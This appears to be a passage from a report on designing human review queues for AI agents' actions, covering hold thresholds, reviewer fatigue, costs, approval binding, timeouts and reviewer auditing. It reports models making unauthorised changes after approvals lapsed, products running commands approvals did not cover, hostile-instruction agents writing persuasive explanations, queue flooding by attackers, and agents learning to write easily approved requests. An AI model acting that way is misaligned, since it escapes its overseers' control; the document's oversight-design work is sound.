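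Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a similar rule for a language model that answers questions with help from experts. The system should send an answer to an expert if the expected loss from an error is greater than the marginal cost of adding an item to the queue. That cost includes the expert's time and all the extra waiting the item causes, even for questions that haven't arrived yet. As the queue grows, the system should accept less reliable answers without review.

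Their formula for the loss from clearing a queue can be adapted to an agent's actions. Let w be the loss from keeping one action waiting for the length of an average review. If b actions are waiting and no more arrive, clearing them has an expected loss of w × b(b + 1)/2 from waiting. Holding one more action adds w(b + 1). If the reviewer's time for each action counts as a loss of 1 and w is 0.5, then:

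H = 1 + 0.5(b + 1)

With M = 100, B = 10 and a reviewer who is always right, the guard should change its thresholds like this:

| Actions already waiting | H | Hold when p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.02 and 0.80 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.04 and 0.60 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.06 and 0.40 |
| 16 or more | 9.5 or more | no holds |

The branch deletion, with p = 0.3, is worth holding while no more than ten actions are waiting. When more are waiting, the guard should block it and let the agent look for another way. If the reviewer catches only 60% of harmful actions, no action is worth holding once eight are waiting. The example leaves out actions that arrive later, which would also have to wait longer, so a busy team should stop holding actions even sooner.

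A rule that always requires approval for certain kinds of action can't adjust in this way. If an operator insists on approving every payment, payments keep joining the queue however long it gets. The operator therefore needs enough reviewers for the busiest periods or has to accept that some payments will be late. If the guard also holds uncertain actions, it can hold fewer of them at busy times so that reviewers have time for the payments.

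### Learning only from reviewed cases

A rule like this requires an estimate of how often the software is wrong, which may have to come from the reviewers' decisions. Saketos and colleagues designed an algorithm, KL-PBD, for this situation. It starts with no information about how accurate the language model is at each level of confidence. It receives feedback on whether an answer was right only if it sends the answer to an expert, and only after the expert has reached it in the queue.

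A simple learning rule can get stuck under these conditions. If the model is right 70% of the time at some confidence level, there is about an even chance that the first two answers an expert checks are both right. A rule that uses the average so far would then estimate the accuracy as 100% and stop sending such answers for review. Without more evidence, it would never correct the estimate.

KL-PBD avoids this by using the lowest accuracy still plausible given the reviews so far. With no reviews at a given confidence level, it assumes the model is always wrong at that level, so it sends answers to the expert unless the queue is too long. As the expert confirms more answers, the estimate rises and the algorithm starts to accept answers without review.

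Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematics and medical questions. They measured a model's confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. On the medical questions, the model Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A method that assumed the confidence score was accurate had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best version of KL-PBD. On the mathematics questions, where the score predicted accuracy better, that method did about as well as the original KL-PBD.

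Lykouris and Weng found a similar problem with whole categories of posts. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. Reviewers always take the next post from the longest queue, which is always the text queue, so they never see a video. With no data about videos, the software leaves all of them up. The researchers propose sending some posts to the front of the queue because the software can learn most from them, but never more than one at a time.

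A guard for agents could get stuck in the same ways. If it wrongly allows a kind of action, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone sees the damage. If it wrongly blocks one, no one may ever notice, because the agent takes another route and the user doesn't complain. An operator who wants the guard to improve therefore needs reviews of some actions that wouldn't otherwise be worth holding.

Both algorithms assume that reviewers always give the right answer, but the experiments with permission prompts show that many don't. A guard that learned from careless approvals would rate harmful actions as more likely to be acceptable. It would then send fewer of them for review, leaving fewer chances to correct it.

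### Faster drafts and longer queues

Agents can also create work for reviewers by producing drafts quickly. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two ways for a team to do the same tasks. In the first, people do each task themselves, which takes an hour on average and varies little. In the second, an AI system drafts each task almost instantly and a person spends half an hour checking the draft. But 15% of the drafts contain an error that the check misses, and each of these later needs another two hours and 20 minutes of work on average.

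The AI system reduces the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but it makes that time much less predictable, which lengthens waits according to the queue formula. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, tasks wait about 42 minutes for someone to start on them, compared with 33 minutes when people do everything themselves. Waiting and human work together take about 93 minutes either way, because the longer wait cancels out the nine minutes saved.

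AI starts to shorten the queue when the team is busier. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the team working without AI is so close to capacity that saving nine minutes per task outweighs the effect of the extra variation. AI can also let a team keep up with work that would otherwise keep piling up, provided that checking and later repairs together take less human time than doing the task by hand. How fast the AI produces the draft doesn't affect that comparison.

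Bartolucci and Vivo keep the number of incoming tasks fixed, but agents that work quickly may also submit more work, which would lengthen the queue even if every draft were good. There are signs of pressure on reviewers of AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did take place. Some of the unreviewed pull requests may have been too minor to need a reviewer, so this finding doesn't prove that people were overloaded.

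A long queue can also lead a sensible reviewer to check less. In the model, the reviewer glances at each draft and estimates the probability that it contains an error. A proper check is worthwhile only if that probability is above:

θ / (κK)

Here θ is the harm from delaying other tasks per unit of time spent checking, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. Congestion increases θ, so the reviewer lets riskier drafts through unchecked. In one example, Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common, and the extra work raised the threshold for checking from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore checked a smaller range of drafts even though more drafts contained errors.

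This problem differs from approval fatigue because even a well-rested reviewer with 40 requests waiting might rightly decide that reading each one carefully would do more harm through delay than it would prevent. Holding fewer actions or adding reviewers would solve it, but a rule telling reviewers to be more careful wouldn't.

### When more holds make review worse

Fatigue may make a large workload even more harmful. Turan simulated the effect of fatigue using the same 125 agent actions as in the test of the guard. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action during the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

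Turan then varied the share of actions that the guard held and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the reviewer approved them. The simulation also covered reviewers who tired sooner or later:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share to hold | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard holds everything |
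|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the guard holds every action, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews catches only one in five of the dangerous actions among the last 60 or so. Holding 64% of the actions cuts the number of reviews from 125 to 80. The guard then allows some dangerous actions without review, but the reviewer catches enough of the others to make up for it.

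This pattern follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. If the reviewer's catch rate stayed the same, holding more actions would always stop more dangerous ones, even at a low catch rate, because nobody catches an action that the guard has allowed. The simulation shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Some decline is plausible, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. But they refused only about 17% even at the start, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts by catching them all. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, while a real one could take a break or hand over to a colleague. And about two thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The percentages in the table are a poor guide to how many actions a team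 should hold for review.

An operator could measure a more realistic curve by planting known-bad requests in the queue and comparing how many of them reviewers catch after 10, 50 and 100 reviews. A flooded queue is also a security weakness, because overloaded reviewers are more likely to approve something harmful.

### What review costs in money

For some agents, human oversight is the largest running expense. McKinsey's 2026 guide *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent for a customer service task in banking, while the tokens the model processes make up 20% to 25%. These shares exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance. Token costs are much higher for tasks that need a lot of computing, such as writing code, so the split doesn't apply to every agent.

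McKinsey expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of runs when a bank uses agents to sign up new customers. If the split between oversight and token costs were the same there and specialists reviewed 15% of runs, one review would cost about as much as the tokens for 20 runs. Halving the number of reviews would then cut the variable cost by more than a third, compared with about a ninth for halving the price of tokens.

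Agents can save money even when human review is expensive. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30, even with two to four teams of people overseeing the agents. Less valuable work might not justify that much oversight.

A later McKinsey report repeats the 70% to 75% figure and suggests ways to cut these costs by more than half. According to ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, these methods include using cheaper models for simple tasks and checking a sample of outputs instead of all of them. McKinsey warns that checking less often in regulated banking work is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency. If a bank holds only the sampled outputs, the others take effect without a person's approval, so reviewers can estimate how often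 the agent makes mistakes but can stop only the mistakes in the sample.

Human review may also become a smaller share of the total cost because spending on tokens rises, even if review gets no cheaper. In November 2026, Bautzer reported in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* that token spending could easily reach 20% of banks' total labour costs, partly because agents use many tokens when they communicate with one another.

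## How a review queue for agents is built

A *review queue* is a store of held actions waiting for a person, with rules for their order, who reviews them and when they expire. Suppose a user has asked an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent has proposed a command that deletes 12 branches from the team's server, and the guard has held it. The application that runs the agent then has six things to do:

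1. Store the exact command without running it, along with the latest commit (saved version) on each branch.
2. Save the agent's state, so that the run can continue from the same point later.
3. Notify someone who can answer the question.
4. Record the decision, who made it and when.
5. After an approval, check that nothing relevant has changed.
6. Run or cancel the command and give the agent the result.

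### From interception to outcome

The application stores the command because the agent might otherwise write a slightly different one after approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software that agents use, stores the tool's name, its arguments, the records they refer to and a risk assessment. The system runs this stored copy if the reviewer approves it, and otherwise sends the agent the reviewer's reason for rejecting it. A user who rejects a command with "only the local ones" has therefore also told the agent what to do next.

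Saving the agent's state means no program has to keep running while the request waits. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's agent-building kit, explains how to turn the state into text and store it in a database. The saved text includes the application's own data, so a developer who keeps passwords there will copy them into the database too. If the developer releases a new version of the agent during the wait, the old state may not work with it. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the state and keeping the old version of the kit installed beside the new one.

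The last step can go wrong if the application crashes after deleting the branches but before recording the deletion. When it restarts, it may run the command again, which could delete a new branch that a colleague has since created under one of the old names. A repeated payment would be worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the application gives each operation a permanent ID before starting it and uses the same ID for every retry, so that the outside service can return the earlier result instead of acting twice. If the service can't do this, someone has to find out what happened.

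### Why approval must match the exact action

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. The makers have since fixed all 17 flaws. In 12 cases, the product ran something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed after the approval. For example, a user approved a command on the screen, and the product ran it with arguments that the display had left out. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, the product would still run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it. The advisories show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

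A user's approval of a branch deletion could fail to match what the agent deletes in two ways. A user who approves deleting 12 named branches hasn't approved a command that deletes every branch beginning with "feature-", even if both covered the same branches when the agent wrote the request. If a colleague adds a commit to one of the branches while the request is waiting, the user has approved deleting an outdated version.

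Agent frameworks differ in how they connect an approval to an action. In the versions that Santos-Grueiro examined, LangChain matched approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands ran every waiting action once the user confirmed. Neither rechecked outside conditions before running them. OpenAI's kit ties a decision to the call's identifier and to a *fingerprint* of its arguments, a short code that changes if the arguments do. That would catch a changed command, but not new work on a branch. *Approved Too Late* (2026) distinguishes between whether an action is acceptable when somebody checks it and whether the approval still holds when the action runs.

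An agent may not notice that an approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on tasks where someone withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, while the agent was working. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Each model did 36 runs with no signal that the approval or its conditions had changed, and 36 with a notice. Without a signal, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, often because they had no way to find out. A notice cut these numbers to one and zero. But the smaller models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-7B still made the change in 10 and 15 runs despite the notice, and when Sonnet had to look up the status itself, it did so in 22.

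The software that makes the change should therefore also do the check, in the same step. Otherwise a colleague could add a commit between the check and the deletion. Git supports this for branches. The command can name the commit that each branch should be on, and the server refuses the deletion if the branch has moved. Santos-Grueiro built a version that also checks the approval in the same step. In tests on other services, this fuller check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds, far less than the wait for a human reviewer.

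A single approval also has to meet all the conditions. Suppose a colleague approves deleting a branch and then adds a commit to it. The user approves deleting the new version but later withdraws that approval. Separate checks for an approval that is still in force and an approval that names the latest commit would both pass, because the colleague's approval satisfies the first and the user's satisfies the second. But no approval still in force covers the current version of the branch.

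Some designs put an approved action through the guard again. In *Right to History* (2026), the action goes back through every check except the hold, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. In *Faramesh* (2026), an approval is only one more input to the guard's policy, so a reviewer can't approve something the policy forbids.

Standing approvals are less closely tied to an exact action. OpenAI's kit lets a reviewer approve a tool for the rest of the run, and the approval remains in effect when the application stores the run's state. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* describes an optional setting that lets a user reply "trust" to approve every later call to the same tool in that session. If the tool is a general command line, a user who replies "trust" with one branch in mind also approves any other command the agent runs there during the session.

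### What continues to run during a hold

A model can propose several tool calls in one turn. In OpenAI's kit, the calls that need no approval can go ahead, then the whole run pauses and returns all the waiting requests together, including any from agents working under the main one. If a reviewer answers only some of them, the run proceeds with those and pauses again for the rest.

The cloud company Cloudflare allows a much longer wait. According to its *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a job can wait months for approval without keeping an agent running. Cloudflare's *Limits* adds that a waiting job doesn't count towards the number a customer may run at once. If the customer is already at that limit when the approval arrives, the job has to queue before it resumes, and the facts can change again during that delay.

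In Strands Agents, a "confirm" verdict stops the agent's loop but lets other tool calls from the same batch finish. If the agent tries to delete a branch and update a page listing the team's branches in one batch, the page may change even if the user then refuses the deletion. A developer can avoid this by holding the entire batch before any of it runs.

When several guards disagree, Strands Agents follows the decision with the highest priority, in this order: deny, confirm, guide, transform, proceed. A fixed rule that requires confirmation for deletions therefore overrides a model that would allow one, and nobody has to review an action that another guard has denied. If a guard crashes, the run fails by default, but the developer can choose to block or allow the action instead.

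grith's *The quarantine digest* describes a guard that works at the level of the operating system and gives each system call a risk score. It denies calls that score above 8 and holds those above 3 and up to 8. A hold freezes only the *thread* that made the call, meaning one line of work within a program. The program's other threads continue, so the agent's screen still responds while the user decides.

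| System | What waits | What continues | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's kit | The whole run, once the turn ends | Other calls in the same turn | Set by the developer |
| Cloudflare | One job | All other jobs | Set by the developer; can be months |
| Strands Agents | The agent's loop | Other calls in the same batch | Set by the developer |
| grith | One thread | The program's other threads | Five minutes by default |

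The agent can also keep working while an action is held. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent is told that its request is waiting, works on something else and receives the decision when it comes. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for guards, also recommends letting an action proceed if it doesn't depend on the held one. It requires a cap on held actions in each session, beyond which the guard denies new ones. This is a cruder version of the rules that hold fewer actions when the queue is long. It is hard to know which actions depend on the held one. An agent that assumes the branches will be deleted may have to undo later work if the user refuses.

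### What the reviewer sees

Products differ in which actions they send to people for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that Claude Code, Cursor and several others request approval for each command by default, while LangChain and ChatGPT Actions request it for each use of a tool. For the branch deletion, a request to approve the use of Git would be little help to the reviewer unless it also listed the branches.

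AWS recommends showing reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the possible consequences, with the main factors highlighted. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises including only as much context as the reviewer needs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), which catalogues design decisions for the software around a model, recommends opening the request with that software's own reason for stopping, before any words from the agent. This order seems right, because an agent following hostile instructions may give a persuasive explanation, and a reviewer who reads it first may let it influence how they judge everything else.

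Following this advice, a request about the branches might contain:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason for the hold | The user didn't say whether to include the server's branches |
| Exact effect | Deletes the 12 branches listed below from the team's server |
| The user's words | "Clean up old branches" |
| Facts from the server | Three branches contain unmerged work; a colleague updated one on Tuesday |
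| Chance of undoing it | This server has no restore option |
| If nobody answers | The request expires at 5 p.m. and the branches stay |
| The agent's explanation | Nobody has changed most of these branches for six months |

The application should take the facts from the server, not from the agent's summary. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the user's original limits and what the agent had done.

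Reviewers also need options besides approving or rejecting an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends letting them change a high-risk action before it runs. Here, the user could take the three branches with unmerged work off the list and approve the other nine. The shorter list is a new action, so the guard should check it again.

### Who may approve

Many teams send review requests to a shared channel, where whoever has time may read them. *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions*, a guide from the security company Arcjet, describes routing each request to the named owner of the AI system, who knows what the system is for. That works well for questions such as whether a support agent should issue refunds at all. But the owner of a coding agent asked to delete old branches probably doesn't know what the user meant by "old", or whether a colleague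 still needs one of the branches.

It is better to send each question to whoever has the missing fact. Deleting a branch, for example, may need answers from both the user and the colleague who last worked on it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a reviewer shouldn't benefit from the approval. Users who review their own agents break this rule because they want the task finished, but only they can say what they meant the agent to do. The rule is easier to follow, and matters most, when the harm would fall on someone other than the user.

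For higher-risk actions, AWS suggests several reviewers or approval through a separate channel. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of harmful actions and wrongly refuses 8% of wanted ones. If two reviewers must both approve an action and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84% of harmful actions and wrongly refuse about 15% of wanted ones. In practice they would probably catch fewer harmful actions, because two people reading the same incomplete request tend to miss the same thing. Each may also read less carefully because they expect the other to be careful. A second reviewer helps more if they know something the first doesn't.

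### Order and grouping

A held action does no harm while it waits, but the loss from delaying it grows. The order of review should therefore depend on that loss rather than on how dangerous each action is. A standard scheduling rule divides the loss from each hour of waiting by the time the review will take, and puts the highest result first. Suppose delaying a branch deletion loses 1 unit of value an hour and the review takes one minute, while delaying a data migration loses 12 units an hour and the review takes six minutes. The results are 1 and 2, so the reviewer should start with the migration even though it takes longer.

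A request that will expire in ten minutes should move up the queue if the automatic outcome when it expires would do more damage than making the others wait. Requests should also move up as they age, because otherwise a steady supply of urgent work could keep the branch deletion at the bottom forever.

Potential harm should still affect the review order in two cases. If reviewers become less careful during a shift, they should see the most dangerous requests early on. When people review actions that have already run, the most harmful ones should come first, because the damage may be spreading.

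Grouping similar requests saves time when one answer settles them all. If an agent asks to delete 12 branches, the user only needs to answer "Did you mean the server's branches?" once. But the user has to consider separately whether anyone still needs each branch. If each has a 3% chance of containing work that someone needs, there is a 31% chance that at least one does. With only an "approve all" button, the user must either accept that risk or refuse every deletion, including the harmless ones. A queue can group requests on the screen and still accept a separate answer for each.

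### When nobody answers

If no reviewer responds, a request can expire and block the action, expire and allow it, pass to another reviewer, or wait indefinitely. Four of the five agent programs that Joshi checked on this point waited indefinitely. This also blocks the action, but it gives the agent no signal to try something else.

Most of these designs block the action when a review times out. *Right to History* treats a timeout as a rejection, AARM does not let deferred actions run on a timeout, and Arcjet recommends rejection for anything irreversible. Allowing the branch deletion on a server with no restore option has a much higher expected loss than blocking it, so blocking is the easy choice.

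With the values used earlier (M = 100 and B = 10), the queue should allow a held action on expiry if its probability of harm is below about 0.09. But this calculation assumes that unanswered requests are no more dangerous than others. An attacker who knows that unanswered requests are allowed can act at three in the morning, or flood the queue so that nobody reaches the harmful request in time. Allowing actions on expiry therefore makes sense only where the possible harm is small or easy to undo. Arcjet accepts it occasionally for low-stakes actions, if the developer chooses it deliberately.

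*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an example of treating silence as consent. For medium-risk actions, the user gets a notification and has about 30 seconds to cancel. This adds almost no delay, but it protects only people who are looking at the screen.

Passing an unanswered request to a second person makes an answer more likely. In Cloudflare's example for expense claims, the system sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. If each of two people has an independent 80% chance of answering in time, only 4% of requests go unanswered. But the second person may know less. A manager can decide whether the team should delete old branches, but not what the user meant by their request to the agent. If the manager doesn't answer either, the system must still allow or block the action when the request expires.

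The right time limit depends on whether anyone is there to review the call. grith sends a desktop notification after about 15 seconds and blocks the call after five minutes. If the session has no screen to show the request on, grith blocks the call at once unless the operator has chosen to allow and log such calls. For an overnight run, an immediate block is better than a five-minute wait for someone who is asleep. The agent can leave the server's branches alone, finish the rest of its work and list the deletions for review in the morning. The software also needs a reliable way to detect whether a person is present. Joshi counts a turn as watched only if a person typed the message that began it.

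### Email quarantine as an older example

For many years, email systems have held suspicious messages for people to review. By default, Microsoft holds messages that its filters identify as spam or phishing for 15 days, and an administrator can choose any period from one to 30 days. It holds messages with malware for 30 days. When the period ends, Microsoft permanently deletes the message, so a lack of response counts as refusal, but only after the recipient has had weeks to review it.

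Who may release a message depends on why the filter stopped it. By default, Microsoft lets recipients view and release their own spam and ordinary suspected phishing. They can't release malware or messages the filter rates as high-confidence phishing. At most, an administrator may let them request the release of these messages, and then approve or deny each request. This resembles Chen and colleagues' distinction between actions to ask about and actions to refuse. A recipient knows whether they want a newsletter, but wanting an attachment doesn't make it safe for everyone else on the network.

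Agent queues could use this division of authority, but not the same time limits. An email can sit in quarantine for two weeks because the message doesn't change and the delay affects at most its reader's work. Holding an agent's action may stop an entire run, and if the action would delete branches, those branches can change within the hour.

### Checking that review works

The first thing to test is the queue. Jarmak distinguishes a review that can stop an action from one that only records a rejection and leaves the action able to run. An operator can check which kind a queue provides by rejecting a harmless test command and seeing whether it runs anyway. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends causing failures on purpose. For example, shutting down the notification service for an hour would show whether held actions expire as intended.

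Planting test requests in the queue measures how well reviewers judge agents' actions. These requests should include unusual but acceptable actions as well as harmful ones, or a reviewer who refuses everything will get a perfect score. They must also be unable to do damage if approved, as in Anthropic's experiment. If they look artificial, reviewers will learn to spot them, and the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate for real requests.

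In a second review, another person decides some of the same real requests, and the operator calculates the *overturn rate*, the share of first decisions that the second reviewer would reverse. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first decision, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. The operator should also sample approvals and rejections separately. If reviewers approve 970 of 1,000 requests, a random sample of 50 would contain only one or two rejections, too few to show whether reviewers are refusing good actions. A low overturn rate can mean that the first decisions were sound, or that both reviewers were careless and approved everything.

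Time per decision is easy to record but hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, whether complex requests take no longer than simple ones, and whether reviewers no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise. Any of these could mean that a reviewer is tired or has learned the job. Planted requests can help distinguish the two, because a faster reviewer who still catches them is probably just more skilled.

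Monitoring reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and its measures become less reliable once reviewers know their employer judges them by the results. For example, a reviewer who must spend 30 seconds on each request can leave it open without reading it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting each reviewer's load, which addresses one cause of hasty decisions, as well as monitoring review times and override rates.

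None of these checks finds harmful actions that the guard allowed without review, so the operator also has to sample allowed actions. Suppose a guard allows 10,000 actions in a week, 500 of them with risk scores just below the threshold for a hold. A reviewer checks 100 of the 500 and finds four that the guard should have stopped, which suggests about 20 in the whole group. The reviewer also checks 100 of the other 9,500 and finds none, but the true rate there could still be as high as 3%, or 285 actions. Sampling near the threshold is an efficient way to improve it, but provides almost no information about harmful actions that scored far below it. Finding those requires a much larger sample or reports from people who notice the damage.

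Operators should be careful about training agents on the queue's decisions. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers treat those approvals as successes, and the agents learn to write requests that are easy to approve. Comparing approvals with planted requests and second reviews would help keep such mistakes out of the training data.

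### Asking reviewers for their reasons

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that reviewers state their reasoning before they approve a high-stakes action. The interface might display the question "What assumption does this approval rest on?" For the branch deletion, the assumption would be that nobody needs the unmerged work on three of the branches. Writing that down could prompt the user to ask whether it's true. In a related proposal, reviewers record their own decision before seeing what the agent recommends, so that the recommendation can't sway them.

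Both ideas adapt earlier research on how people use AI advice, and the paper includes no experiment of its own. Having reviewers state a reason could plausibly keep them from approving by reflex, but they may soon type the same phrase every time or have another model write it. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that people dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI.

Stating reasons also takes time. The reviewer who can handle 20 requests an hour returns decisions in 15 minutes on average when 16 arrive each hour. If a written reason adds 30 seconds to every three-minute review, capacity falls to about 17 an hour and the average time to a decision rises to 52 minutes. If only one request in ten requires a reason, the average rises to about 16 minutes. This supports the paper's suggestion to ask for reasons only for high-stakes actions.

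Most advice about reviewers has a similarly thin basis. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field made up largely of conceptual arguments and controlled studies of artificial tasks, with little on how people oversee AI systems in real work. The measures in this section divide roughly as follows:

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Showing the user's limits and the action's combined effect | Tested: fewer unsafe approvals among 80 volunteers |
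| Rechecking approval at the moment of action | Tested in software: the protected services refused changes that had lost approval |
| Planting dangerous requests | Used to measure reviewers, but not tested as a way to improve them |
| Routing to a named owner, second reviewers, load limits | Recommended |
| Tracking time per decision and overturn rates | Recommended |
| Written reasons, deciding before seeing the agent's advice | Recommended for agents, based on research in other settings |

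An operator with a busy queue could test whether written reasons help by requiring them for a random half of the planted requests and comparing how many harmful ones reviewers catch in each half. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 75%, it would need about 150 harmful requests in each half. A small team might take a year to plant that many without reviewers noticing, but a large company could do it in weeks.
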